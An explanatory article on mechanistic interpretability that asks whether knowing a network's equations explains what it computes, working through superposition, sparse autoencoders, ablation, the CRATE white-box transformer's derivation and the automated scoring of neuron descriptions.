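# Does knowing a neural network's equations explain what it computes?

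## What it means to know a network's equations

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Engineers choose the form of the function, and training adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs come close to the desired ones on a large set of examples. Anyone who has the finished network can write down every calculation it performs. For most networks of practical interest, knowing these calculations has not shown anyone why a particular input leads to a particular output, or what the network would do with an unfamiliar kind of input.

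Interpretability is the field that works on this gap, and its branch mechanistic interpretability studies a network's internals as well as its outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that branch, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, where the programmer has every instruction but no explanation of what the instructions are for.

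Some researchers build white-box models, networks whose layers they derive from a stated mathematical objective instead of choosing them by trial. In one such model, CRATE, the designers derived the attention layer as a step that compresses the data. Other researchers study networks small enough to write out exactly. Both groups start with an unusually good understanding of the equations, but it is an open question how much that understanding reveals about the trained network.

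### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly all the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. The result, called the residual stream, is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

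A standard layer has two parts, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP). Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, an attention head (one of several that work in parallel) computes a score for that token and every earlier one, and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. It then multiplies the tokens' vectors by a matrix, takes their weighted sum, and adds the result to the current token's stream. The MLP treats each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. A common choice of function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The function's outputs are the neurons.

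Most current models apply layer normalization (LayerNorm) before each part. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies and shifts each entry by learned amounts (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). For example, the vector (4, 2, 0, −2) has an average of 1, so centring gives (3, 1, −1, −3), and dividing by the standard deviation of about 2.24 gives roughly (1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34). The vector (40, 20, 0, −20) gives the same result, because LayerNorm discards a vector's overall size and keeps the proportions among its centred entries.

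Many recent models use RMSNorm, a variant of layer normalization. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) explains that RMSNorm omits the subtraction of the average and the learned shift. The omission seems to matter little in practice, since *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) reports that models with either operation produce internal vectors with similar orientations.

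The division makes the network harder to analyse because the divisor changes with every input. Analysts usually treat the divisor as a constant and merge the rest of LayerNorm into the neighbouring matrices. Elhage and colleagues left LayerNorm out of their 2021 equations on these grounds. So even when the exact formula is available, people often reason with an approximation.

### Three claims about a known network

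A team that says it understands a layer may be making any of three claims. The formula claim is that the team knows the operation the layer performs. The design claim is that the designers' account of what the operation achieves is true of the trained weights. The prediction claim is that this account correctly predicts what the network does on new inputs.

The formula claim holds for every network whose code is available, white-box or not, but it does not imply the design claim. A derivation shows what an operation would achieve under certain assumptions about the weights and the data, but training adjusts the weights to reduce the error, whether or not those assumptions still hold.

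Attention, for example, has a short, public formula, and its name suggests that a large weight marks a token that matters to the output. From 2019, researchers argued over whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour. One problem is visible in the formula, where each weight multiplies a vector. Looking at the weights alone ignores the vector's length, as Ferrando and colleagues note, and a large weight on a very short vector contributes almost nothing.

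The design claim can also hold without the prediction claim, and vice versa. An account may be true of the weights but too vague to predict anything, or it may predict well on familiar inputs for the wrong reasons and then fail on unfamiliar ones.

Mechanism-level transparency means knowing the operation each layer performs and the values of its parameters, which is the formula claim with the numbers filled in. Behaviour-level transparency means having a description that is short enough to use and correctly predicts what the network does, including on new inputs. Without the length condition, the full list of weights would qualify, because running the network with them gives its exact output. White-box designers hope the design claim will lead from mechanism-level to behaviour-level transparency.

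Behaviour-level transparency differs from what Barez and colleagues call behavioural interpretability, the study of a model as a black box through its inputs and outputs. A usable description may come from outside testing or from the weights. In the same survey, Barez and colleagues propose measuring an explanation's value by giving it to people, asking them to predict the model's behaviour on held-out inputs, and subtracting from their accuracy the accuracy of people who had no explanation.

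### Features, neurons and superposition

A short description needs units larger than single weights. The usual unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". Features are hard to define more strictly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and preferred to call a property a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular.

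Some neurons in image models each stand for one feature. If all neurons did, understanding a network would mostly mean labelling them. In language models such neurons seem to be rare, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features.

The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles can grow exponentially with *n*. Using these directions increases the network's capacity but causes interference, since an active feature looks like a faint trace of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. The extra capacity is worth the interference when features are rare, because two rare features are seldom active at the same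 time.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this on very small networks that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

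The residual stream of a large transformer is under similar pressure. Elhage and colleagues estimated in 2021 that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. But superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress.

The word "sparse" has several meanings in this literature. In the experiment above, it means that each feature is absent from most inputs. Activation sparsity means that most of a network's units are zero or near zero on any one input. Weight sparsity means that most of its parameters are exactly zero. A network can have one of these properties without the others, so one with very few connections may still have most of its units active on every input.

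### Three features in two dimensions

A network with three features and two hidden units is small enough to work through by hand. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use it to show when overlapping storage succeeds. The input x lists the strengths of the three features, none of them negative. A matrix W turns x into a hidden vector h = Wx. The columns of W are three arrows of length one, set 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). To read the features back, the network measures how far h points along each arrow, which amounts to multiplying by the transpose W^T, and applies ReLU. The whole network is

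ReLU(W^T W x).

Two arrows at 120 degrees have a dot product of −1/2, so the matrix W^T W has 1 in each diagonal position and −1/2 everywhere else. Some inputs and their outputs, rounded to two places:

| Input x | Hidden vector h | W^T h | Output after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 0.5, 0) | (0.75, 0.43) | (0.75, 0, −0.75) | (0.75, 0, 0) |
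| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, whatever the feature's strength. The interference falls entirely on the two absent features, where it is negative, and ReLU removes it. The 2022 toy-model paper gives the general rule. On inputs where only feature *i* is active, the error that interference adds to the reading of feature *j* grows with ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)², where W_i and W_j are the two features' directions and b_j is a constant offset. The offset is zero in this example, so a negative overlap between the directions adds no error.

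When two features are active, each lowers the other's reading, so (1, 1, 0) comes back as (0.5, 0.5, 0). If the second feature is only half as strong as the first, it disappears from the output. When all three are equally active, the hidden vector is (0, 0), the same as for an empty input, and Shi and colleagues point out that no decoder could tell those two cases apart. The failure on (1, 1, 0) is milder because, as long as at least one feature is absent, the two hidden numbers still determine the strengths of all three, and a better readout would recover them.

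The network's mechanism is fully transparent here, since all six numbers in W are on the page. Suppose a designer describes the network as packing three features into two numbers and restoring them. If each feature is active on 5 percent of inputs, independently of the others, then about 95 percent of the non-empty inputs contain exactly one active feature, and the description passes almost every test on such data. It fails every time on data where features come in pairs. Someone who multiplies out the matrix will find this failure in a minute. In a network with thousands of features, nobody can check all the combinations, and the description may be the only guide to what the network does.

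Inspecting the hidden units one at a time does not help much either. The first equals x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃ and the second equals 0.87(x₂ − x₃), so each responds to more than one feature.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. Shi and colleagues take two features stored in two neurons, one each, and rotate them by 45 degrees. Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features' directions are still at right angles, so they don't interfere, and rotating back restores the original. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that random starting weights sometimes assign several features to one neuron and that training then strengthens the overlap, even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a network has too few neurons for its features.

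### Autoencoders, circuits and ablation

The feature directions were given in the worked example, but researchers have to estimate them in a trained language model. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second model trained to rewrite the network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Its encoder maps an activation vector to a much longer list of non-negative numbers, one per candidate feature. Its decoder multiplies each number by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the total size of the numbers, and the penalty on size drives most of them to zero.

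In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's commercial language model. Their largest autoencoder had about 34 million candidate features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The reconstructions missed up to 35 percent of the variance in the activations, and the researchers wrote that they lacked rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computation. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 result that supports this caution, in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

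Features are what a network represents. A circuit is a subset of units and connections that researchers propose as the part of the network that uses features to perform a task. The main test is ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with zero or its average, or setting a weight to zero, and seeing what changes. The circuit is necessary if ablating it makes performance on the task collapse, and sufficient if performance survives ablating everything else.

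The results of these tests depend heavily on the inputs. In the three-feature network, when the input is (1, 0, 0), setting the second hidden unit to zero leaves the output at (1, 0, 0), while setting the first to zero makes the output all zeros. By the usual standard, the first unit is necessary and sufficient for feature 1, and a researcher who stopped there could label it the feature-1 neuron. But when the input is (0, 1, 0), setting that same unit to zero lowers the reading of feature 2 from 1 to 0.75. The unit also carries part of feature 2, which a test on feature 1 could not have shown. Redundancy misleads in the opposite direction, because ablating one pathway may change nothing if a second can do the same job, even though the network normally relies on the first. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically accounts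 for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to explain.

Papers on circuits often call a circuit faithful once it passes both tests. In the stricter sense, faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the network's computation as well as its output. If two programs sort the same list by different methods, a description of one is not a faithful account of the other, even though their results are identical. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features similarly. They rank a replacement that preserves the model's behaviour well below an account that predicts the effects, inside the network and at its output, of changes that were not used to construct the account.

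## CRATE: attention derived to compress tokens

CRATE, short for Coding RAte reduction TransformEr, is a family of transformers whose layers are derived from a stated mathematical objective. In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) derived the attention layer as a step that compresses the tokens, and replaced the MLP with a step that makes them sparse. They call the networks "mathematically fully interpretable" and apply the description to the learned representation as well as the architecture. The formulas are public, so the claim to check is that each trained layer performs the step it was derived to perform.

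### The sparse rate reduction objective

Yu and colleagues start from the idea that a good representation is cheap to record. Take N tokens, each a vector of d numbers, and place them side by side as the columns of a matrix Z. (In an image model, a token is a small patch of the image.) The coding rate of these tokens is

R(Z) = ½ log det(I + c ZᵀZ), with c = d/(Nε²).

It estimates how much information it would take to record every token to within an error of ε, if the tokens came from a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution centred on zero. The matrix ZᵀZ contains the dot product of every pair of tokens, and I is the identity matrix. The determinant grows when the tokens are long or point in many directions.

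Suppose there are two tokens of length one, and c = 1. If they are perpendicular, the determinant is 2 × 2 = 4 and the rate is ½ log 4, or 0.69 in natural logarithms. If they are identical, the determinant is 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 and the rate drops to 0.55, because recording the same vector twice takes less information than recording two different ones.

Real tokens fall into groups, so the designers also measure the rate group by group. They assume K subspaces of p dimensions each, and describe subspace k by a matrix U_k whose columns are p perpendicular directions of length one. U_kᵀZ is then the part of every token that lies in subspace k. The compression term adds up the coding rates of these parts:

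R^c(Z) = R(U₁ᵀZ) + … + R(U_KᵀZ), with p in place of d in the constant c.

The full objective, sparse rate reduction, is

R(Z) − R^c(Z) − λ‖Z‖₀,

where ‖Z‖₀ counts the nonzero entries of Z and λ sets how much sparsity matters. Maximising it spreads the tokens out as a whole, packs them tightly within their subspaces and leaves few nonzero entries.

### From gradient descent to attention

The designers turn the objective into a network by algorithm unrolling. An iterative algorithm repeats one kind of update until the answer is good enough. To unroll it, they write out a fixed number of updates, treat each update as a layer, and learn the constants by training. *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models* (Hu, Zou and Xu, 2024) traces the approach to a 2010 paper by Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun, which unrolled a sparse-coding algorithm into linear operations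 followed by ReLU.

Each CRATE layer makes two updates. The first, attention, is meant to lower R^c, and the second handles the other two terms of the objective. The objective determines only the form of the layers. Training sets the matrices U_k by reducing errors on a task such as image classification, and the standard training loss has no term for compression.

To lower R^c, gradient descent moves Z a small step of size κ against the gradient, which is the direction in which R^c rises fastest. Write γ for the constant p/(Nε²), and A_k for the matrix of dot products between the tokens' parts in subspace k. The gradient is

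γ Σ_k U_k U_kᵀ Z (I + γA_k)⁻¹.

Computing this exactly takes a large matrix inverse for every subspace, so Yu and colleagues make two replacements. They replace the inverse with I − γA_k, the matrix version of approximating 1/(1 + a) by 1 − a, which is accurate when a is small. They then replace the remaining A_k with softmax(A_k), where softmax is the function that ordinary attention uses to turn scores into weights. Their reason is that each token should be compressed against tokens from its own group, and softmax gives the most weight to tokens with high dot products. They give no bound on the error this introduces. The update becomes

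Z ← (1 − κγ) Z + κγ · MSSA(Z), where MSSA(Z) = γ Σ_k U_k U_kᵀ Z softmax(A_k).

MSSA (multi-head subspace self-attention) has the form of ordinary attention, with one head per subspace. Each head projects the tokens into its subspace, scores each pair by a dot product, takes weighted averages and maps the result back. An ordinary head uses separate matrices for the "queries" and "keys" that produce the scores and the "values" that it averages, while a CRATE head uses U_kᵀ for all three. Yu and colleagues also derive a similar formula as the best way to remove noise from a single token drawn from a mixture of such subspaces.

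The layer they build is simpler than the update they derive:

Z ← Z + MSSA(Z).

It omits the factor 1 − κγ, which shrinks the input before attention adds to it.

### Sparse coding in place of the MLP

After attention, the remaining goals are a large R(Z) and few nonzero entries. Yu and colleagues introduce a square matrix D, called a dictionary, and look for a sparse matrix that gives back the attention output when multiplied by D. They assume that the columns of D are close to perpendicular, so multiplying by D barely changes the dot products between tokens. R therefore stays about the same, and the layer only has to increase sparsity.

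Counting nonzero entries makes for a hard optimisation problem, so the designers penalise the sum of the entries' sizes instead and require every entry to be zero or positive. They then take one step of a standard method, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). Writing Y for the attention output, the step is

Z = ReLU(Y + ηDᵀ(Y − DY) − ηλ).

It uses Y as a first guess at the sparse matrix. DY is the reconstruction from that guess, and Y − DY is its error. The term ηDᵀ(Y − DY) adjusts the guess to reduce the error, with η as the step size. Subtracting ηλ then lowers every entry slightly, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. If D is the identity matrix and η and λ are both 0.1, as in the published code, the token (0.50, 0.005, −0.30) becomes (0.49, 0, 0).

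In a longer version of the paper by Yu and colleagues, removing this step cut accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 70.8 to 61.9 percent. The step's derivation is looser than attention's, and the designers call the link to the objective heuristic. They also give a stricter derivation, which assumes that the tokens entering the step are perpendicular and of length one. They expect this to hold at initialization, when the weights are random. The stricter version reached 68.6 percent accuracy.

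### Layer-by-layer measurements on ImageNet

Because CRATE has a stated objective, researchers can measure whether its layers optimise it. Yu and colleagues passed 1,000 ImageNet images through a trained network, CRATE-Small, and recorded R^c after every attention step and the share of nonzero entries after every ISTA step. Both quantities fell from layer to layer "in most cases". The share of nonzero entries rose at the last layer, which they attribute to the classifier that uses that layer's output. Networks of other sizes behaved similarly, and an untrained network did not optimise the two quantities effectively. The learned subspaces were also close to perpendicular, as the derivation assumes, although the published code does not enforce this.

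Yu and colleagues did not find the same progress when they measured an ordinary vision transformer (ViT), so the pattern seems to come from CRATE's design and not from transformers in general.

These curves support the design claim for the network as a whole, but they are weaker evidence about attention. Each point is the value of R^c after one layer's attention, and between consecutive points the tokens also go through an ISTA step, which sets many entries to zero. R^c could therefore fall across the layers even if attention raised it every time. Each layer also has its own subspaces, so the measured quantity changes along the curve. To test attention itself, one would have to measure R^c just before and just after the attention step, using the same subspaces.

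### The missing first-order term

Hu and colleagues made that comparison in a 12-layer network with only attention updates, using 196 tokens, 384 dimensions and 6 heads. They drew the input from a Gaussian distribution, chose random perpendicular directions for the subspaces, and set both the step size and γ to 1. At every layer, the update increased R^c, which means that the step designed to compress the tokens expanded them. R^c also generally kept rising with depth.

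A single one-dimensional token, with z = 1 and γ = 1, shows why. The compression term is R^c = ½ log(1 + z²) = 0.35, and its gradient is z/(1 + z²) = 0.5. A gradient descent step of size 0.1 gives z = 0.95 and lowers R^c to 0.32. In the attention formula, softmax over a single token gives a weight of 1, so MSSA(z) = z. The implemented update therefore gives 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.1, which raises R^c to 0.40.

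Hu and colleagues trace the error to the series behind the approximation. R^c is half the sum of log μ over the eigenvalues μ of the matrices I + γA_k, all of which are at least 1. Near μ = 1,

log μ ≈ (μ − 1) − ½(μ − 1)².

Lowering the first-order term, μ − 1, makes the eigenvalues smaller, but lowering the second-order term, −½(μ − 1)², makes them larger, because that term becomes more negative as μ grows. The shrinking factor 1 − κγ comes from the first-order term and attention comes from the second, so a layer that keeps attention but drops the factor increases the eigenvalues.

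Restoring the first-order term did not solve the problem when Hu and colleagues compared several updates in the same stripped-down network. The exact gradient lowered R^c, but the update with both terms of the series and no softmax still raised it. The likely reason is the size of the tokens, because the approximation 1/(1 + a) ≈ 1 − a has the wrong sign once a exceeds 1. If the Gaussian entries had a variance of one, then by random-matrix theory the relevant values of a would lie between about 36 and 484. The CRATE derivation assumes tokens of length one, for which the same calculation gives about 0.09 to 1.26, where the approximation is much better.

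### What the shrinking factor changes

Hu and colleagues did not include in their comparison the update that Yu and colleagues derived, which has both softmax and the shrinking factor. The table shows how this update, with a step of 0.1 and γ = 1, changes the single token above and two perpendicular tokens of length one in a single two-dimensional subspace.

| Update | One token: new length | One token: R^c | Two tokens: R^c |
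|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Exact gradient | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Derived, with shrinking factor | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.67 |
| Implemented, without it | 1.10 | 0.40 | 0.77 |

With the factor, the update replaces part of each token with a weighted average of the tokens. This leaves a single token unchanged but pulls two different tokens together, so R^c falls, though less than under the exact gradient. Without the factor, the update adds the average to the full token. R^c then rises because the added length outweighs the closer alignment.

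The result also depends on γ. The derived update multiplies a single token's length by 1 − κγ(1 − γ). It therefore shrinks the token when γ is below 1 and lengthens it when γ is above 1, whereas the exact gradient always shrinks it.

In a complete CRATE network, LayerNorm makes the omission matter less than the table suggests. The code outline that Yu and colleagues published applies LayerNorm before attention and again before the ISTA step. LayerNorm removes a vector's overall size, so Z + MSSA(Z) and ½Z + ½MSSA(Z) give the ISTA step the same input. The second expression is the derived update with κγ = ½.

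A full layer update, Z + MSSA(Z), raises the R^c of the two perpendicular tokens from 0.69 to 1.38. Rescaling both tokens to length one then lowers it to 0.68, slightly below the starting value. So whether this attention step compresses the tokens depends on whether one measures R^c before or after the rescaling. The stripped-down network of Hu and colleagues consists of the update alone, so it shows the effect before rescaling. Their result refutes the claim that the update as written lowers R^c, but it leaves open what attention does to the tokens' directions in a network with LayerNorm.

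### The learned output matrix

CRATE's code also departs from the derivation in how each head writes its output. In the derived formula, each head uses the same matrix, U_k, to read the tokens and to write its result back. Yu and colleagues replaced the output-side U_k matrices, along with the constant γ, with an independently learned matrix W. They first described this as a simplification of the implementation, and in the longer version of the paper they add that it greatly speeds up training.

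Putting the derived matrix back in place of W lowered CRATE-Base's ImageNet accuracy from 70.8 to 63.3 percent. But using W removes the guarantee that a head compresses the tokens within its own subspace, because W can send the result in any direction. Hu and colleagues write that this change "contaminates the framework and sacrifices the mathematical interpretability".

The free matrix W also limits what the sign analysis can show about the standard model. Training could in principle set W to the negative of the derived matrix, which would turn the addition into a subtraction. So determining whether a trained CRATE head compresses or expands its tokens requires the values in W as well as the formula.

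To see how much the derivation contributes, Hu and colleagues trained several variants on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, sets of small images in 10 and 100 classes. CRATE-C uses the derived output matrix. CRATE-N uses it too but subtracts the attention term, so that the step lowers R^c as intended. CRATE-T transposes the output matrix, a change the derivation doesn't justify.

| Variant | Output matrix | Attention term | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
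|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE-C | Derived | Added | 76.87 | 43.40 |
| CRATE-N | Derived | Subtracted | 81.52 | 55.11 |
| CRATE-T | Derived, transposed | Added | 85.49 | 60.59 |
| CRATE | Learned separately | Added | 86.67 | 62.40 |
| CRATE-Fix | Random, never trained | Added | 80.73 | not reported |
| CRATE-Identity | Identity matrix | Added | 83.18 | not reported |

Correcting the sign improves accuracy by almost five points on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the objective has some use. But the derived matrix with the original sign does worse than a random one, and the best variants depart from the derivation. The standard model also has the advantage of more parameters, 5.71 million against 3.94 million for each of the others.

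The longer version of the CRATE paper includes a decoder, a network meant to reverse the compression, which subtracts the attention term. Oddly, this gives its attention step the same sign as the one in CRATE-N, which Hu and colleagues built to compress more faithfully.

### The whole objective on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Hu and colleagues also tracked the complete objective through CRATE and the C, N and T variants, each with 12 layers. They wrote it as a quantity to minimize, λ‖Z‖₀ + R^c(Z) − R(Z). In networks with random weights, the objective fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose. They take this as partial confirmation of the design, since the stack as a whole reduces the objective through most of its layers. They suspect that the ReLU in the ISTA step compresses the tokens and makes up for what attention does wrong.

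The curve is weaker evidence for the derivation than it appears. CRATE-C and CRATE-N apply the attention term with opposite signs, yet the objective falls in both, so a falling objective can't show that the attention step works as derived. The objective is also a sum of three terms, so a drop in the number of nonzero entries could lower it without any compression.

Training then raised the cost that CRATE is meant to reduce, at every layer in all four variants, with rare exceptions in the last few layers of CRATE-C. Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained networks compress too much and discard useful information, and that training undoes some of this compression to improve classification.

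This seems to conflict with the ImageNet measurements, where training made the layers compress and sparsify more effectively. The two teams used different data and plotted different quantities. Yu and colleagues plotted R^c and sparsity separately and left out R(Z), while Hu and colleagues plotted the sum of all three terms. Training can also raise this sum at each layer while the sum still falls from one layer to the next. But the studies disagree about the untrained network, which made little progress in one and clear progress in the other. The equations alone do not show which way training will move these quantities, because training chooses the weights to reduce classification errors.

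### Evidence in favour of the objective

The value of the objective is correlated with how well trained networks generalize. Hu and colleagues trained 64 models from the CRATE family on CIFAR-10, varying the batch size, learning rate, width, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and CRATE variant. Models with a lower average value of the objective tended to have a smaller generalization gap, the difference between the loss on new images and the loss on training images. Kendall's coefficient, which measures agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.445 for networks of width 384 and 0.407 for networks of width 768. This was higher than for any of the 22 other measures they tried, including several based on the size of the weights.

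This correlation does not show that lowering the measure makes a network generalize better. Hu and colleagues tested that more directly by adding the measure at the last layer to the training loss. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 76.87 to 77.61 percent for CRATE-C, but only from 86.67 to 86.79 percent for the standard model. Adding the measure at a randomly chosen layer at each step lowered accuracy in all four variants. They caution that their experiments are small and that the measure isn't properly defined for ordinary transformers, whose heads use separate matrices for queries, keys and values.

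CRATE also performs fairly well for a network that has had so little engineering. CRATE-Base reached 70.8 percent accuracy on ImageNet with 22.8 million parameters, while a ViT of nearly the same size reached 72.4 percent.

When Yu and colleagues trained CRATE only to classify images, its attention weights often traced the outlines of objects, although they had not designed it to do this. The attention weights of a ViT trained in the same way did not. To find the source of the difference, they swapped components between the two architectures and scored how well the attention maps overlapped with real objects. CRATE scored 23.9 and the ViT 14.1. A ViT with CRATE's attention scored 22.0, and a ViT with CRATE's ISTA step scored 18.4. Most of the effect therefore comes from CRATE's attention layer, which uses one matrix where a ViT uses three. Of the four models, the ViT was the most accurate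 at classification, at 80.9 percent, and CRATE the least, at 74.2 percent.

The designers arrived at this form of attention through the derivation, and this form has a visible effect on what the network does. That effect does not depend on whether the step lowers R^c, and the designers found it by looking at attention maps, as they would have with any other network.

### Later white-box transformers

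Researchers continue to build on CRATE, and some repeat the original description of it. *Interpretable and Sparse Linear Attention with Decoupled Membership-Subspace Modeling via MCR2 Objective* (2026) still calls it "fully mathematically interpretable". Members of the original team have included the approach in a textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026), which presents transformers and other deep networks as unrolled algorithms that compress their input step by step. The 2026 edition adds a derivation of a causal CRATE, in which each token draws only on earlier ones, as language models require.

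Other models change the derivation itself. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) describes one, the Token Statistics Transformer of Wu and colleagues, which starts from a reformulated rate-reduction objective. The model's computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, whereas CRATE's attention compares every pair of tokens.

In *Towards Interpretable and Efficient Attention*, Wen, Huang and Li (2025) use a small set of representative tokens to derive an attention layer that takes less compute from the same compression term. They approximate a matrix inverse with softmax, much as CRATE does, and acknowledge in a footnote that this inverts the sign of the update. To handle this, they multiply the update by a learned step size, so training determines whether each layer moves down or up the gradient. They tested the layer only on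 images because they doubt that a simple union of subspaces suits every kind of data, including language.

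## The CRATE language model: neurons under built-in sparse coding

CRATE's ISTA step is meant to apply sparse coding inside every layer, whereas a sparse autoencoder applies it to a network that is already trained. If this step works, each of CRATE's neurons might stand for one feature, and people could label the neurons directly. To test this, Bai and Ma (2024) built a CRATE language model in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* and compared its neurons with those of GPT-2, an ordinary transformer. They report that CRATE's neurons are up to 103 percent more interpretable.

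### Changes for language

Bai and Ma added a causal mask, which sets the attention weights on later tokens to zero, so that the model predicts each token only from earlier ones. Their code keeps the image model's separately learned output matrix, so the attention layer still differs from its derivation.

They changed the ISTA step more. In the image model the dictionary D is square, so a layer has as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Bai and Ma made D four times wider than the stream, to match the number of neurons in a GPT-2 layer. Their largest model has 12 layers, with 768 stream dimensions and 3,072 neurons in each. The step now starts from zero and runs two iterations. Writing Y for the attention output after LayerNorm, these are

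A₁ = ReLU(ηDᵀY − ηλ)

A₂ = ReLU(A₁ + ηDᵀ(Y − DA₁) − ηλ).

The entries of A₂ are the neurons' activations. The layer's output is DA₂, a sum of dictionary columns, each multiplied by its neuron's activation. This output replaces the residual stream, whereas an MLP adds its output to the stream.

The original derivation assumed that the columns of D are close to perpendicular. But D has four times as many columns as dimensions, so some have to overlap, which builds a form of superposition into the design. The second iteration is supposed to deal with the overlap by subtracting what the active neurons already account for, which lowers the activation of any neuron that merely points in a similar direction.

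Two ISTA iterations may be too few to leave only the correct neuron active. Suppose two columns of length one have a dot product of 0.8, and a token vector is ten times the first column. With the published settings, where η and λ are both 0.1, running ISTA until it converges gives activations of 9.9 and 0, so only the correct neuron is active. Stopping after two iterations gives 1.82 and 1.42, so the second neuron also responds strongly to the first neuron's feature. Training can reduce this problem by lengthening the columns, which has the same effect as a larger step size, or by moving them apart. The equations don't show how much training reduces it, so Bai and Ma had to examine the trained neurons.

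### Scoring a description of a neuron

The 12-layer model has almost 37,000 neurons, too many for people to inspect by hand. Bai and Ma used an automatic method from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), which works in four steps:

1. Run a large body of text through the network and record the neuron's activation on every token. Bai and Ma used about 8 million tokens from the Pile, a public text collection.
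2. Show a language model, the explainer, the five excerpts with the highest activations, along with the activation on each token. The explainer writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
3. Give the description to a second language model, the simulator, together with excerpts that have no activations marked. The simulator predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. The score is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and 0 if they are unrelated.

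*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's version sets negative activations to zero and scales the others to whole numbers from 0 to 10. OpenAI used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. To save compute, Bai and Ma used two much weaker models, Mistral-7B-instruct and LLaMA-2-7B. A low score may therefore mean that the neuron has no simple meaning, that the explainer missed the meaning, or that the simulator applied the description badly.

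The score also depends on the test excerpts, and Bai and Ma report three versions. The top-and-random metric uses five excerpts on which the neuron is most active and five random ones, each 64 tokens long. The random-only metric uses the five random excerpts. The third metric follows *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper by Bricken, Templeton and colleagues in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. In Bai and Ma's version, its excerpts are eight tokens long. They are sampled from the neuron's whole range of activation, because a neuron with several meanings can seem to have only one in the excerpts that activate it most.

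A neuron that is rarely active may stay at zero throughout five random excerpts, which leaves nothing to predict. Adding top excerpts solves that problem but favours descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" covers every activation of this feature, and its score will hardly drop if the test contains few other uses of "stop".

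### What counts as a high score

Ordinary neurons usually score low. OpenAI found that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, scored at least 0.8. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) cites an average of 0.147 for the neurons in one GPT-2 XL layer, compared with 0.718 for directions that OpenAI had optimised to be easy to explain. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports an average of about 0.12 for random GPT-2 XL neurons, with GPT-4 as the explainer and a GPT-3.5 model as the simulator.

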